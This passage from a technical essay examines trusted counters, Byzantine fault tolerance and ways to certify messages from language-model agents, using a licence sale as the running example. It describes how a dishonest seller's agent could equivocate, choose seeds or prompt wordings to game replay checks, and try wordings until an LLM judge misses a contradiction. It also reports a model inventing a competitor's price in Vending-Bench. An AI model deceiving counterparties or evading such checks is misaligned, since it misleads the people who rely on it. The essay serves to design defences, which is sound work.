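Run 4 breaks the rule that correct participants deliver the same message, so no such protocol exists. Yet nobody in that run equivocated, since A sent only one text and B told the same false story throughout. The same argument works for larger groups if A, B and C each stand for f participants.

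Transferable signatures fix this. C doesn't act on B's claim until B forwards A's certificate for m′, which B has in runs 2 and 3 but can't forge in run 4. Broadcast then works by simple forwarding again, and non-equivocation ensures the forwarded certificates never conflict.

The impossibility depends on a strict definition of broadcast. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) points out that A could wait to hear what C received before delivering anything. A and C might then agree on m′, although A had sent m. A weaker form of broadcast may therefore be possible with non-equivocation alone and 2f + 1 participants. It would be of little use in the sale, because everyone could agree on an award the seller never made.

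### Turning crash tolerance into Byzantine tolerance

With both tools, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults. The conversion doesn't change the number of participants or messages, but it makes the messages longer.

Each participant keeps a list R of the messages it has received and a list S of those it has sent. To send a message m, it raises its counter to k, signs the bundle (k, m, R, S) and sends it. The receiver then does the following:

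1. It checks the sender's signature and checks that k matches the length of both lists.
2. It checks the signature on every message in R and S.
3. It starts a fresh copy of the sender's program, feeds it the inputs in R and compares the outputs with S.
4. It repeats these checks on the messages in R, because each of them must also follow from its own sender's inputs.

It passes m to the original protocol only after that. Suppose the seller's program awards licence 41 to the higher of the first two bids it receives. B and C send signed bids of $60,000 and $50,000. If the agent announces that C won, anyone who replays the program with the two attached bids gets B as the winner and rejects the announcement. The agent can't lower B's bid either, because B's signature would no longer match.

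*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine* divides active misbehaviour into equivocation faults and evasion faults. A participant commits an evasion fault by sending a message that could not follow from what it had received. The trusted component rules out equivocation between valid messages, and replay catches evasion. A Byzantine participant can then do little more than stay silent or ignore messages, which crash-tolerant protocols can often survive.

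Clement and colleagues call their construction "clearly not a practical strategy", because each receiver replays nearly the whole system. They suggest reusing earlier checks and saving agreed checkpoints. Another way to avoid replay is to run the program inside protected hardware and rely on attestation, as in RECIPE. Madsen's doctoral thesis applies this approach to business processes that several companies run together, so that no company can lie about which steps it has taken.

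### What the consistency property leaves open

The translation also guarantees a property that Clement and colleagues call consistency. When any two correct participants have received valid messages from the same sender, the histories behind those messages are either identical or one is a prefix of the other, meaning that it contains the same steps but stops earlier. For example, if B has seen the agent's first seven steps and C has seen its first five, C's five match the first five of B's.

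Delivering messages in order would not stop a Byzantine agent from telling B and C different things. The agent could build two histories that match up to step 4 and then diverge, and send the end of one to B and the end of the other to C. Each history could be a correct run of the program, and each buyer would receive its messages in the right order. Consistency prevents this because each step has one slot and every message includes the earlier ones.

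The property doesn't limit how far behind C may be. The agent can show B the award in step 7 and never send C anything after step 5. Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues (2023) had to design around this problem in *Communication-Efficient BFT Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*. Their protocol asks participants to commit to a value before the group decides, and a faulty participant could present an older state of its log from before its commitment. Yandamuri and colleagues note that the hardware can't control when a participant adds an entry or make it show the latest one. They therefore tie log positions to rounds of the protocol and use one attestation to report where all of a participant's logs end.

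Consistency also doesn't ensure that the agent considered every message it was sent. Suppose it ignores B's $60,000 bid, waits for a $40,000 bid from another buyer and attaches only that bid and C's. The replay succeeds, and C wins. B may complain, but in a network with unlimited delays nobody can tell a suppressed bid from a late one. Clement and colleagues also assume that inputs from outside the system are valid. If the agent invented an instruction from the seller not to deal with B, the replay would accept it as an input.

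Even with non-equivocation, a group may agree on a value that only a faulty member proposed. According to *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021), a system with non-equivocation and signatures can reach "weak" Byzantine agreement despite any faulty minority, but with that many faults it cannot reach "strong" agreement, which admits only values that correct participants proposed.

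### Replaying a language model

In the translation, every participant runs a program that the others know and that always produces the same output from the same inputs. An agent built on a language model seldom fits this description, because it draws words at random and its arithmetic can vary with server load. The people who need to check it also rarely have its full prompt or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

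The random draws are the easiest problem to fix. A computer generates them by a formula from a starting number, the seed, so the agent can record the seed as an input. But an agent that picks its own seed can try thousands until the model awards the licence to its favourite buyer, and the replay will then succeed. The seed should therefore come from something the agent doesn't control, such as random numbers supplied by both bidders. The agent must also commit to its prompt before it learns the seed, or it could try different wordings until it gets the result it wants.

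A fixed seed still doesn't guarantee a fixed output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With rounding to three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000 each time, whereas adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips split up long sums. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and all later words depend on that choice.

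Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified varying batch sizes as the main cause in September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes its finding that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. Zhu (2025) reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the company sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. After it changed the software so that the order of the sums no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Without this change, a model given the same prompt and seed could award licence 41 to B when the server is quiet and to C when it is busy.

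Developers quickly turned this into usable software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving system, adopted the method. *BlockLock* (2026) points out that it needs special code for each operation and type of hardware, and slows down even requests that don't need reproducible answers. Newer designs try to reduce that cost:

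- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks it and goes back where the check fails. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the extra work is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs determinism.
- *CoRun* (2026) processes each prompt separately and then generates the answers in batches of constant shape, which it fills up with padding.
- BlockLock keeps processing prompts in shared batches but fixes the batch size for each installation, and protects only the requests that need it.

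*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for one organisation repeating its own runs, as evaluation, debugging and training require. A buyer who checks a seller's agent has less control and needs the same weights and software and, with a design like BlockLock, the same batch size and computation layout. A mismatch between different installations would not prove that the agent cheated.

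The buyer also needs the prompt, which may contain the seller's lowest acceptable price and the other bids. A hash would show that the seller hasn't changed the prompt since committing to it, but the buyer can't run the model on a hash. Many sellers rent a model over the internet and don't have its weights either, so only the model's provider could do the replay. Two buyers could then get the same answer from the provider, but they would have to trust it.

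Attested inference, as in Omega, replaces the replay with a hardware-signed report. The seller could keep the prompt secret and reveal only its hash, but the buyers would have to trust the hardware. In principle, the seller could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs. Producing one for a large language model takes far more computation than running the model.

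Suppose all this works, and C reruns the model and reproduces the award exactly. C then knows that this model produced this text from this prompt and seed. In Clement and colleagues' setting, that would also show that the message was correct, because the program is the agreed protocol. But a language model's weights are not the rules of a sale, so a matching replay doesn't show that the award followed those rules. When Claude Opus 5.5 invented a competitor's price in Vending-Bench, a faithful replay would have reproduced the lie.

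The agent could also run the model once for B and once for C with different prompts, and replaying each run would reproduce its award exactly. A slot prevents the agent from certifying both awards, but it doesn't show which run should have counted.

It is more practical to keep the language model out of the final decision. The model can negotiate, answer questions and collect signed bids, while a short ordinary program applies the published rule and certifies the winner. Anyone with the bids can rerun that program in a fraction of a second without the model's weights. This only works if the seller can write down the rule in advance. If the sale depends on the model's judgement of which buyer is more reliable, the buyers would still have little to check.

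### Are trusted components worth their cost?

Using 2f + 1 machines instead of 3f + 1 saves f machines, but all the remaining ones need trusted hardware. In *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance), Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argue against this trade-off. They propose keeping 3f + 1 machines and using trusted counters to make them faster. In their tests, their FlexiTrust protocols handled up to 185% more transactions than comparable designs with 2f + 1 machines.

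Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Vivisecting the Dissection*, replied to each objection. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, since Gupta and colleagues were promoting their own protocols and several members of Bessani's group had designed systems that Gupta's group criticised, including CheapBFT.

One objection is that customers may wait forever for confirmation. If at most one machine can be faulty (f = 1), a customer trusts a result once two machines report it, because at least one of them must be honest. In a group of three, two machines are enough to complete a transaction. If one of those two is faulty, it can withhold its reply, and the third machine may never have processed the transaction. The customer then has only one reply, which is too few to trust the result.

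Bessani and colleagues accept that this problem is real but note that it also affects some protocols with 3f + 1 machines. To fix it, they propose that every machine that reaches a decision should forward it to the others with proof. They calculate that this adds only 2% more messages for f = 10 and batches of 500 requests. Bandwidth grows more. For 256-byte transactions, it rises by 10% with f = 10 and 89% with f = 30, though a more compact form of proof would reduce the increase.

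Gupta and colleagues also object that these protocols assume ideal hardware. Many rely on Intel's SGX, which protects a running program but doesn't prevent its owner from restarting it with old saved data, so a counter could return to an earlier value. Bessani and colleagues answer that Hybster, one of these systems, never saves its counter or key to disk. A restarted component has neither and can't sign anything, so the machine counts as crashed. This protects consistency but reduces availability, since the whole service stops if more than f components lose power at once.

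The reply doesn't settle the question of rollback for other designs. Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, call rollback a "critical vulnerability" of protocols with trusted components and propose their own way to preserve a component's state.

The third complaint is about speed. Gupta and colleagues regard a counter as an inherent bottleneck because it certifies messages one after another. Bessani and colleagues answer that machines can start work on the next request before finishing the last, and can use several counters in parallel. This part of the reply is convincing because Hybster already did both.

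Bessani and colleagues also analyze how much work each protocol requires. In Gupta and colleagues' basic protocol, the leader sends each proposal to 3f other machines, compared with 2f in MinBFT, an earlier protocol with trusted counters. That means 50% more traffic, and each machine also checks about twice as many signatures. However, only the leader uses its trusted component, whereas every machine does in MinBFT. Bessani and colleagues did not run the two protocols against each other, so their analysis casts doubt on the 185% figure but doesn't provide a better measurement.

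Bessani and colleagues' most serious criticism of FlexiTrust is that a faulty leader could equivocate by using a different trusted counter for each honest machine, just as the seller's agent could name a different counter for licence 41 to each buyer. They don't call this a proven flaw, because the published description leaves out too much to be sure. It doesn't make clear how the machines would agree on the right counter.

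More recent work suggests that 2f + 1 machines can be fast, although designers can't simply remove f machines from an existing protocol. *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for fully asynchronous networks. Mohammad Sadoghi co-wrote both this paper and *Dissecting BFT Consensus*. Machines propose blocks of transactions in rounds, and each block refers to f + 1 blocks from the previous round, where older protocols require 2f + 1. Two sets of f + 1 blocks may have only one honest machine in common. If the group used an earlier protocol's two-round rule, an attacker who kept delaying that machine's messages could prevent it from ever reaching a decision.

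Xie and colleagues show that three rounds restore progress, but the expected wait then grows with f. With four rounds, the expected wait is at most eight rounds, whatever the size of the group. Fides processed 400,000 transactions a second across distant data centres, more than any system they tested it against, including several with 3f + 1 machines. Xie and colleagues assume that other safeguards prevent rollback and most other attacks on the protected hardware, so their result doesn't address Gupta and colleagues' objection on that point.

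A single seller who certifies awards in named slots can ignore most of this dispute, because the buyers don't vote on anything. The dispute matters when several companies keep a joint register, such as a register of licence holders. To tolerate one dishonest company, they need either three members with trusted components or four without them. Bessani and colleagues stress that extra machines help only if they fail independently, which requires different software and administrators. Three competitors who can't find a fourth company they all accept may find it easier to agree on trusted hardware.

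## Certified messages compared with free-form model text

A register of licence holders consists of short entries in a fixed format, but most of what a seller's agent writes is ordinary text. A trusted counter can certify both, because it receives only a hash of each message. It guarantees that everyone who checks a slot finds the same message, character for character. It doesn't interpret the message, so two buyers can read the same text and still expect different things.

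### When equal bytes are enough

Suppose the agent announces awards in the form GRANT(licence 41, B). A conflict rule for such messages fits on one line:

GRANT(ℓ, b) conflicts with GRANT(ℓ′, b′) exactly when ℓ = ℓ′ and b ≠ b′

Any program can check whether two licence grants conflict. If each licence has its own slot, the check is unnecessary, because two grants of the same licence conflict exactly when their bytes differ, and the trusted component won't bind a second text to the slot.

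This works because the format meets two conditions. First, each award can be written in only one way, so different bytes always mean different awards. If this condition fails, the component only refuses harmless rewordings. Second, each message has only one meaning, so buyers who hold the same bytes hold the same promise. If this condition fails, the agent can equivocate with a single certified message.

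Even machine formats can fail the second condition. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, consists of named fields. Suppose the agent certifies a message in which the field "buyer" occurs twice, first with the value B and then with C. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. B's software could read an award to B while C's software reads an award to C, from the same bytes in the same slot. A format for certified messages therefore has to forbid repeated fields. To meet the first condition, it also has to fix the order of the fields and the spacing.

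### Five pairs about licence 41

Ordinary language meets neither condition, as these messages show.

| Sent to B | Sent to C | Same bytes? | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Licence 41 is awarded to B." | "B has won licence 41." | No | No |
| "B's bid for licence 41 is now accepted." | "B's bid for licence 41 is not accepted." | No, one letter differs | Yes |
| "Licence 41 goes to B if B pays by Friday." | "Licence 41 goes to C if C pays by Friday." | No | Only if both pay |
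| "I would get your lawyers ready for licence 41." | The same text | Yes | No, because neither is a promise |
| "Licence 41 runs for the usual term." | The same text | Yes | Yes, if B's earlier licences ran for three years and C's for five |

The trusted component refuses the second text in each of the first two pairs, although only the pair with "now" and "not" conflicts.

The third pair conflicts only if both buyers pay. A program can handle such promises if their conditions come from a fixed list. It tries every combination of true and false and reports a conflict if any possible combination awards the licence twice. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, which a program can check quickly. A richer language soon makes the problem unsolvable. In first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about "all" and "some", no program can decide for every pair of statements whether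 they contradict each other.

The fourth text passes any test for contradiction, since it commits the seller to nothing. Both buyers may still pay lawyers because of it.

In the last pair, the certificate is genuine and the slot holds one text, but the buyers expect different terms. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example within one organisation. One agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first means any case that raises a concern, but the second flags only severe ones, and both believe they are enforcing the same policy.

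Free text can also cause contradictions between slots. The slot for licence 41 may hold the award to B, while the certified answer to a question about delivery dates includes a statement that C takes over licence 41 in March. Each slot has only one version, so finding the contradiction requires a conflict rule that covers both texts, and nobody knows how to write a reliable one for free text.

### The uncertified remainder

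An agent can undermine a certified message without changing it. For example, it might certify "licence 41 goes to B" and show C the certificate, then email C that the certificate is a formality for the auditors, that B will withdraw next week and that C should send the deposit as agreed. The counter has worked correctly, but the agent has still equivocated, because the counter does not cover what the agent writes outside its certified messages.

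One response is a rule that only certified messages are binding. Many written contracts contain a similar clause, under which earlier letters and conversations don't count. The buyer can enforce the rule with a payment program that releases money only against a certified GRANT naming that buyer. This program should never read the emails, because a language model that reads both the certificate and the email may approve a payment because of what the email says.

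This rule limits the kinds of binding promises the parties can make. A seller may want to promise help with installation, or a favourable look at B's next bid, and GRANT has no field for either. The parties can add fields, but each new field needs a definition and perhaps its own conflict rule. Promises without a field stay in the emails and aren't binding, so a dishonest agent can promise a lot by email and certify very little. The rule also doesn't protect a buyer who has already spent money because of a hint, although a court might still find the hint misleading.

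### Typed messages and who checks them

Several recent systems make agents fill in forms, so that more of what they need to say fits into certified fields. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange where people's personal agents negotiate with five types of message: a call for proposals, an offer, an acceptance, a rejection and an acknowledgement. Each message has an envelope with its number, sender, recipients and the consent it relies on. It also names a schema, a template that lists the permitted fields. An offer has fields for a value, a time and conditions.

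The exchange itself runs the checks. Its gateways verify the sender's login token, compare each message with its schema and limit how fast an agent can send messages. A policy engine controls when the agent that called for proposals may choose, and the strictest policy allows a choice only after every offer has arrived. The schema check applies to one message at a time, so an acceptance for B and another for C could both pass. Since every message goes through the exchange, it could apply the rule for GRANT centrally, as the adjudicator does in Diplomacy. Lorenzoni and colleagues mention blocking duplicate offers but not conflicting acceptances. With or without that rule, the buyers would have to trust the exchange.

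In the longest test, twelve agents made 9,672 offers in twelve hours, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds per round. The agents were simple Python programs, so these figures measure the message system, not how well language models fill in forms. The two-minute runs under the strictest policy produced no acceptances, the most important messages in a sale.

In the white paper *CoordX Types*, Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) describe their own company's system, which leaves the checks to the participants. The paper reports no performance figures. The participants share a record structured as a tree of signed entries, each attached below one earlier entry. A separate document, called a type, defines the kinds of entry, their fields and the rules an entry must satisfy. The record refers to the type by its hash, so nobody can change the rules midway. Each participant's own software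 applies the rules to the entries it holds.

The language for writing types is deliberately weak. The number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts, so every rule finishes, and participants with the same entries get the same result. The older agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL let messages carry content in languages that include first-order logic, for which no algorithm can always determine whether statements contradict each other. FIPA-ACL also defined its messages by what the sender believes and wants, which recipients cannot check, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out.

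The weak language guarantees an answer about entries that already exist, but even in this language, no program can decide in advance whether two arbitrary rules could ever award the same licence twice.

A CoordX rule may depend only on an entry's past, meaning the entries above it and any that it cites. It may not depend on siblings, which are other entries directly below the same parent, because a sibling that arrives later could overturn an earlier verdict. If the seller's agent posts an award to B and an award to C below the same call for bids, the rules can admit both. The type can then mark the position as "contended", but B sees that mark only if B holds both entries. If the agent shows each buyer only the branch containing that buyer's award, each sees an undisputed award.

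CoordX therefore provides a conflict rule that everyone can compute but doesn't prevent conflicts, so a trusted counter would complement it well. The counter might need to certify very little. In CoordX's ready-made type for calls for proposals, contractors offer prices, and a named timekeeper closes the round with an entry citing the offers it received, the lowest of which wins. Giving the closing entry a single counter slot would prevent two versions of the result, but the timekeeper could still leave out B's offer.

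Messages with defined fields can still contain free text. In CoordX's example, several people approve a document in turn, and each decision contains a verdict and an optional note, which can be any text. Someone could approve a contract and add the note "only without clause 4". A slot would give every reader the same note, but no rule would detect that the note cancels the verdict. Offers in LLM-X have a field for conditions, which raises the same problem if agents are allowed to fill it with prose.

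### Fixing the order of the conversation

Forms restrict single messages, while *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a system, ZipperGen, that also fixes who writes to whom and when. A developer writes the whole exchange as one program based on message sequence charts, which show each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow. The software then derives a separate program for each agent. Every choice in the exchange has an owner, the agent that makes the choice and sends the result to all other agents involved in either branch.

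Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs never get stuck waiting for a message that cannot come. The proof assistant Lean checked their proof. The workflow represents a call to a language model only as a step with typed inputs and outputs, and the proof guarantees nothing about what the model writes.

The proof applies to agents that run the programs derived for them. A dishonest owner could tell one agent to continue a loop and another to leave it, which is equivocation about a single bit. These decisions would be easy to certify because each is either true or false and carries a tag that identifies the choice. For a loop, the slot would also need the round number, since the tag is the same in every round.

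In the paper's main example, two models decide whether a patient has a certain illness. They first form independent verdicts. If these differ, the models exchange verdicts and written reasons until they agree or run out of rounds. A simple function compares the verdicts, so the comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Nothing checks the written reasons, though they can change a model's next verdict.

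A small experiment in the same paper shows that a formally valid program can still be wrong. Bollig and colleagues asked models to write workflows for an arithmetic expression and told them that the whole result should be 0 if a division by zero occurred. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed every formal check on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of its workflows gave the correct result. The other four set only the faulty division to 0 and returned −10.

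### Testing whether agents share a vocabulary

Typed fields can still contain ambiguous words. If the seller extends the format to GRANT(licence 41, B, exclusive), the buyers need to know what "exclusive" covers. Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing a word before agents rely on it. The researchers treat its meaning as the set of cases an agent would apply it to, an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

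Two agents look at the same cases, such as a collection of old licence contracts, and answer yes, no or neutral to whether the word fits. A public log records the answers. Let k be the number of cases in which both agents gave a definite answer, and c the number in which they contradicted each other. The observed rate of contradiction is p̂ = c/k. A small sample can look good by luck, so the procedure calculates an upper limit for the true rate, called a Wilson bound:

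u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

With z = 1.645, the true rate is below u with about 95% confidence. The word enters the certified vocabulary if u is at most a chosen threshold τ and both agents gave definite answers often enough. When c = 0, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), so a threshold of 5% requires at least 52 cases without a contradiction, and a threshold of 1% requires at least 268. With one contradiction, a threshold of 5% requires at least 87 cases.

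For decisions that require agreement, the agents then use only certified words. Schoenegger and colleagues tried this with two versions of a small language model that they had trained to moderate content differently. Two of six words, "benign" and "sensitive", passed, and disagreement on new cases fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. "Harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed, so the agents lost most of the words that a moderator needs.

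Their largest reported reduction in disagreement, 96%, has a similar drawback. In simulated agents whose word meanings differed at random, disagreement fell from 40.7% to 1.8%, but no word passed certification in 95 of the 100 runs. That is a sensible warning against relying on the vocabulary, but it leaves the agents with no certified words to use.

The guarantee covers only single words and pairs of agents. Two agents can agree on "high" and "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". The seller would also have to test its vocabulary with B and C separately. If the seller contradicts each of them in at most 5% of cases, B and C could still contradict each other in up to 10%, assuming everyone gives definite answers. Model updates can invalidate a successful test. In a simulation where one agent's usage changed, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, and a new test had to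 remove the affected word.

The procedure also relies on honest answers. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably cannot recognise the test, feign agreement and later switch to another meaning. But their paper lists agents behaving differently during evaluation as one cause of diverging meanings. A buyer who suspects a seller's agent of double-dealing has little reason to trust its test answers.

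### Certifying a digest of the meaning

Even with a shared vocabulary, agents can word the same promise in many ways, and a slot accepts only one wording. It would be convenient to certify a digest of the promise's meaning that was the same for every paraphrase. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for committees of agents that judge factual claims.

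Each agent submits a verdict, the evidence it used and a written rationale. The verdict is "support", "refute" or "insufficient". The protocol works as follows:

1. It takes the most common verdict and converts each submission in that group into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content in similar directions.
2. It looks for at least 2f + 1 submissions within about 37 degrees of a common centre.
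3. It averages their vectors, rounds the average to a fixed grid and hashes the result together with the verdict.
4. At least 2f + 1 agents sign the hash.

If the rationales are too far apart, the agents can certify the verdict alone or abort.

Xu and colleagues separate four things that a reader might take such a certificate to establish. The first is that honest participants compute the same digest, provided that their machines produce exactly the same vectors. The second is that at least f + 1 honest agents signed it, and the third is that the averaged vector lies near the honest submissions behind it. The certificate doesn't guarantee the fourth, that most of the honest agents favoured the verdict, although this matters most to anyone who acts on it.

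One of their own test rounds shows the gap. Of eight honest agents, five found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. Two dishonest agents then sided with the three, making the vote five to five. The published tie-break favoured "support", and the five supporting rationales were similar enough for the committee to issue a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

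Requiring a lead of one vote prevents this particular attack, but a guarantee requires a lead of more than f votes. In one test setting, that requirement reduced the share of rounds with a certificate from 90% to 72%.

At that level of safety, comparing rationales for similarity can't yield any certified decisions beyond those obtained by counting verdicts. Guaranteeing the verdict from similarity requires more than (n + f)/2 agents in the similar group. That leaves fewer than (n − f)/2 for any other verdict, so the lead exceeds f, which is enough to certify the verdict by counting alone.

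Comparing rationales also failed to keep out bad reasoning. Xu and colleagues generated attacks that kept the honest agents' verdict and cited real evidence, but stretched the conclusion or replaced the reasoning. In a pilot study, the committee certified digests that included such rationales in all ten rounds. Honest rationales varied too much for the filter to separate them from attacks. Accepting 90% of them would require a cutoff about 57 degrees from the centre, but the typical attack lay only 33 to 49 degrees away. When Xu and colleagues tightened the output format, the spread of honest rationales shrank twentyfold and fell below the distance of the attacks, which favours stricter formats over more sophisticated digests.

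A more basic obstacle for a single seller is that a slot needs a test for equality, and similarity between texts can't provide one. A series of small edits can turn an award to B into an award to C. If each version had the same digest as the next, the first and last would have the same digest too. A useful digest must therefore distinguish some nearly identical texts, so an honest paraphrase can get a different digest from the original.

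The committee software had a related flaw. It accepted rationales connected by a chain of similar neighbours, without requiring a common centre. Five rationales chained this way could span up to 149 degrees. The flaw affected five of 73 certificates, but none of them exceeded the intended spread.

The digest retains some information about meaning. Suppose an auditor has only the certificate and receives two later summaries, one faithful to the committee's reasoning and one altered. Using the digest, the auditor would rank the faithful one higher about 74% of the time. With an ordinary hash, the auditor could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

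### A language model as judge

A language model can check whether two messages contradict each other, so it is an obvious candidate for a conflict rule on free text. Xu and colleagues compared such a judge with other methods on their altered rationales. They set each method to raise a false alarm on 5% of honest rationales and measured how many attacks it caught. Each range covers different kinds of attack.

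| Method | Altered rationales caught |
|---|---|
| Trained sentence encoder, which produces the vectors | 0–8% |
| Overlap of words with the other agents' texts | 38–80% |
| Overlap of cited evidence | 0% |
| Small model trained to detect contradictions | 5–25% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 10–50% |

The last two rows come from only ten tasks, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The good result for word overlap also doesn't hold for the sale, where a contradictory pair scores higher than a pair of paraphrases. A common measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts. The paraphrases "Licence 41 is awarded to B" and "B has won licence 41" share three of eight words, a score of 0.38. The contradictory sentences with "now" and "not" share seven of nine, a score of 0.78.

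Newer models do better when the task is narrow. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether documents support or contradict a claim, and reports accuracy above 90% both where the documents conflict and where they don't. Some of the model's errors involve documents that contradict themselves, for example by taking back earlier statements at the end, and an agent could easily send a buyer a message like that.

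Performance is much worse when a contradiction turns up in the middle of another task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of premises, some of which were inconsistent. Five instruction-tuned models detected none of the contradictions. Reasoning models did better, but none reached 95%. The paper suggests that the models treated the problem as an ordinary chain to complete. A judge that receives two messages and a direct question has an easier task, so these scores probably understate what it could do.

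Contradictions in test sets may also be less natural than those in real disputes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted contradictions written by GPT-4.1 into papers to test automated reviewers. Human raters checked 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit naturally into the surrounding text. An agent that wants both buyers to pay would write contradictions that fit better.

Even 90% accuracy is low for this purpose. Suppose a judge examines 10,000 pairs of messages, ten of which conflict, and correctly classifies 90% of the conflicting pairs and 90% of the rest. It catches nine conflicts and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

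A dishonest agent can also search for wording that the judge misses. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty attempts will succeed. An agent with its own copy of the judge could make those attempts before sending anything.

The judge also needs both messages, and a buyer usually has only one. A seller could place a judge inside protected hardware, where it would receive everything the agent sends. Buyers would have to trust a large model as well as the hardware, and they would still have only the model's estimate.

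A judge is more useful for checking the uncertified text. C has both the certificate that awards licence 41 to B and the email that calls it a formality, so C's own model can compare them without access to B's messages. After a false alarm, C only has to ask the seller one question. If the model misses the contradiction, the payment program still won't pay without a certificate naming C.

### What each kind of message allows

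The guarantee gets weaker as messages become less structured. The table assumes that everyone knows each certified message's slot in advance, and it does not show whether the message is true.

| Kind of message | What the slot guarantees | Can a program detect conflicts with other messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no vote | One vote per voter and question | Yes, by comparing the values |
| Award with fixed fields, such as GRANT(licence 41, B) | One holder per licence | Yes, by comparing licence and buyer |
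| Price | One figure per item | Yes, if the format fixes the currency, unit and tax |
| Promise with conditions from a fixed list | One set of terms | Yes, by trying the combinations of conditions |
| Statement in a tested vocabulary | One text, with a statistical limit on disagreement about each word | Partly, because the tests don't cover combinations of words |
| Form with a free-text note | One set of fields and one note | For the fields only |
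| Free-text answer | One text | No, though a model can give an estimate |
| Essay | One text, which may contradict itself | No, and a model's estimate is less dependable |
| Hint or email outside any slot | Nothing | No |

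## Why consistent statements can still be false

Both buyers can hold valid certificates for the same false claim that licence 41 covers Canada, because no message format makes a message true. Buyers want the agent to tell everyone the same thing (consistency), say what is true (truth) and do what it promised (performance), but a slot provides only consistency.

If the agent tells every buyer the truth about Canada, its answers will agree in substance, though not necessarily in wording. But an agent can also be consistent by repeating one lie to everybody. Neither truthfulness nor consistency determines performance. A seller may go bankrupt after a sincere promise, and an agent that lied about its plans may still end up doing what it said. It is less obvious whether having to be consistent also gives an agent a reason to be truthful.

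### How a second audience changes the incentive to lie

The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies this question with a model of a speaker who knows a fact that two listeners don't. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, which means that making them doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, they bind nobody, and the listeners can't verify them.

Suppose the seller also offers licence 42, which any number of buyers can hold. The software it covers suits either hospitals or banks, and only the agent knows which. B runs a hospital, C runs a bank, and each wants the licence only if the software suits its business. A satisfied buyer is worth $3,000 to the seller, while a deceived one is worth $1,000 after complaints and a partial refund. If the buyers believe what they hear, the seller earns the following:

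| The software suits | The agent says | Earned from B | Earned from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | "Hospitals" | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Hospitals | "Banks" | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Banks | "Banks" | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Banks | "Hospitals" | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

In a private conversation, B shouldn't believe the agent. The agent earns more from B by saying "hospitals" whether or not it is true, so it would say it in either case and B learns nothing. C has the same problem with "banks". But if the agent must make one statement to both buyers, it earns $3,000 by telling the truth and $1,000 by lying, whether the software suits hospitals or banks, so both buyers can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

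To state the general rule, let v₁ be the amount by which truth beats lying in the agent's dealings with B when the first fact holds, and v₂ the same amount when the second fact holds. Let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts for C. A truthful statement can then be credible

- to B in private if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0;
- to C in private if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0;
- to both in public if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

In the example, v₁ = 3, v₂ = −1, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3, all in thousands of dollars. Each private test fails, but both sums are 2.

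A second audience can also destroy credibility. Suppose B is a regular customer, and deceiving it would cost the seller $2,000 in lost business. The seller then profits from being honest with B in private, with v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 2. C is a one-off buyer that pays $5,000 and never complains, so w₁ = −5 and w₂ = 5. If the software suits hospitals, the seller earns $3,000 from B by telling both buyers the truth, but $5,000 from C by telling both that it suits banks. B therefore cannot rely on a public statement, although it could rely on the same words in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest letters of recommendation as an everyday example, since the writer may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

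A slot turns separate conversations into something close to a public statement. This discourages the agent from lying only if C acts on the same message and the agent would lose something in its dealings with C by lying. If B is the only buyer who reads the slot, the agent's incentives don't change.

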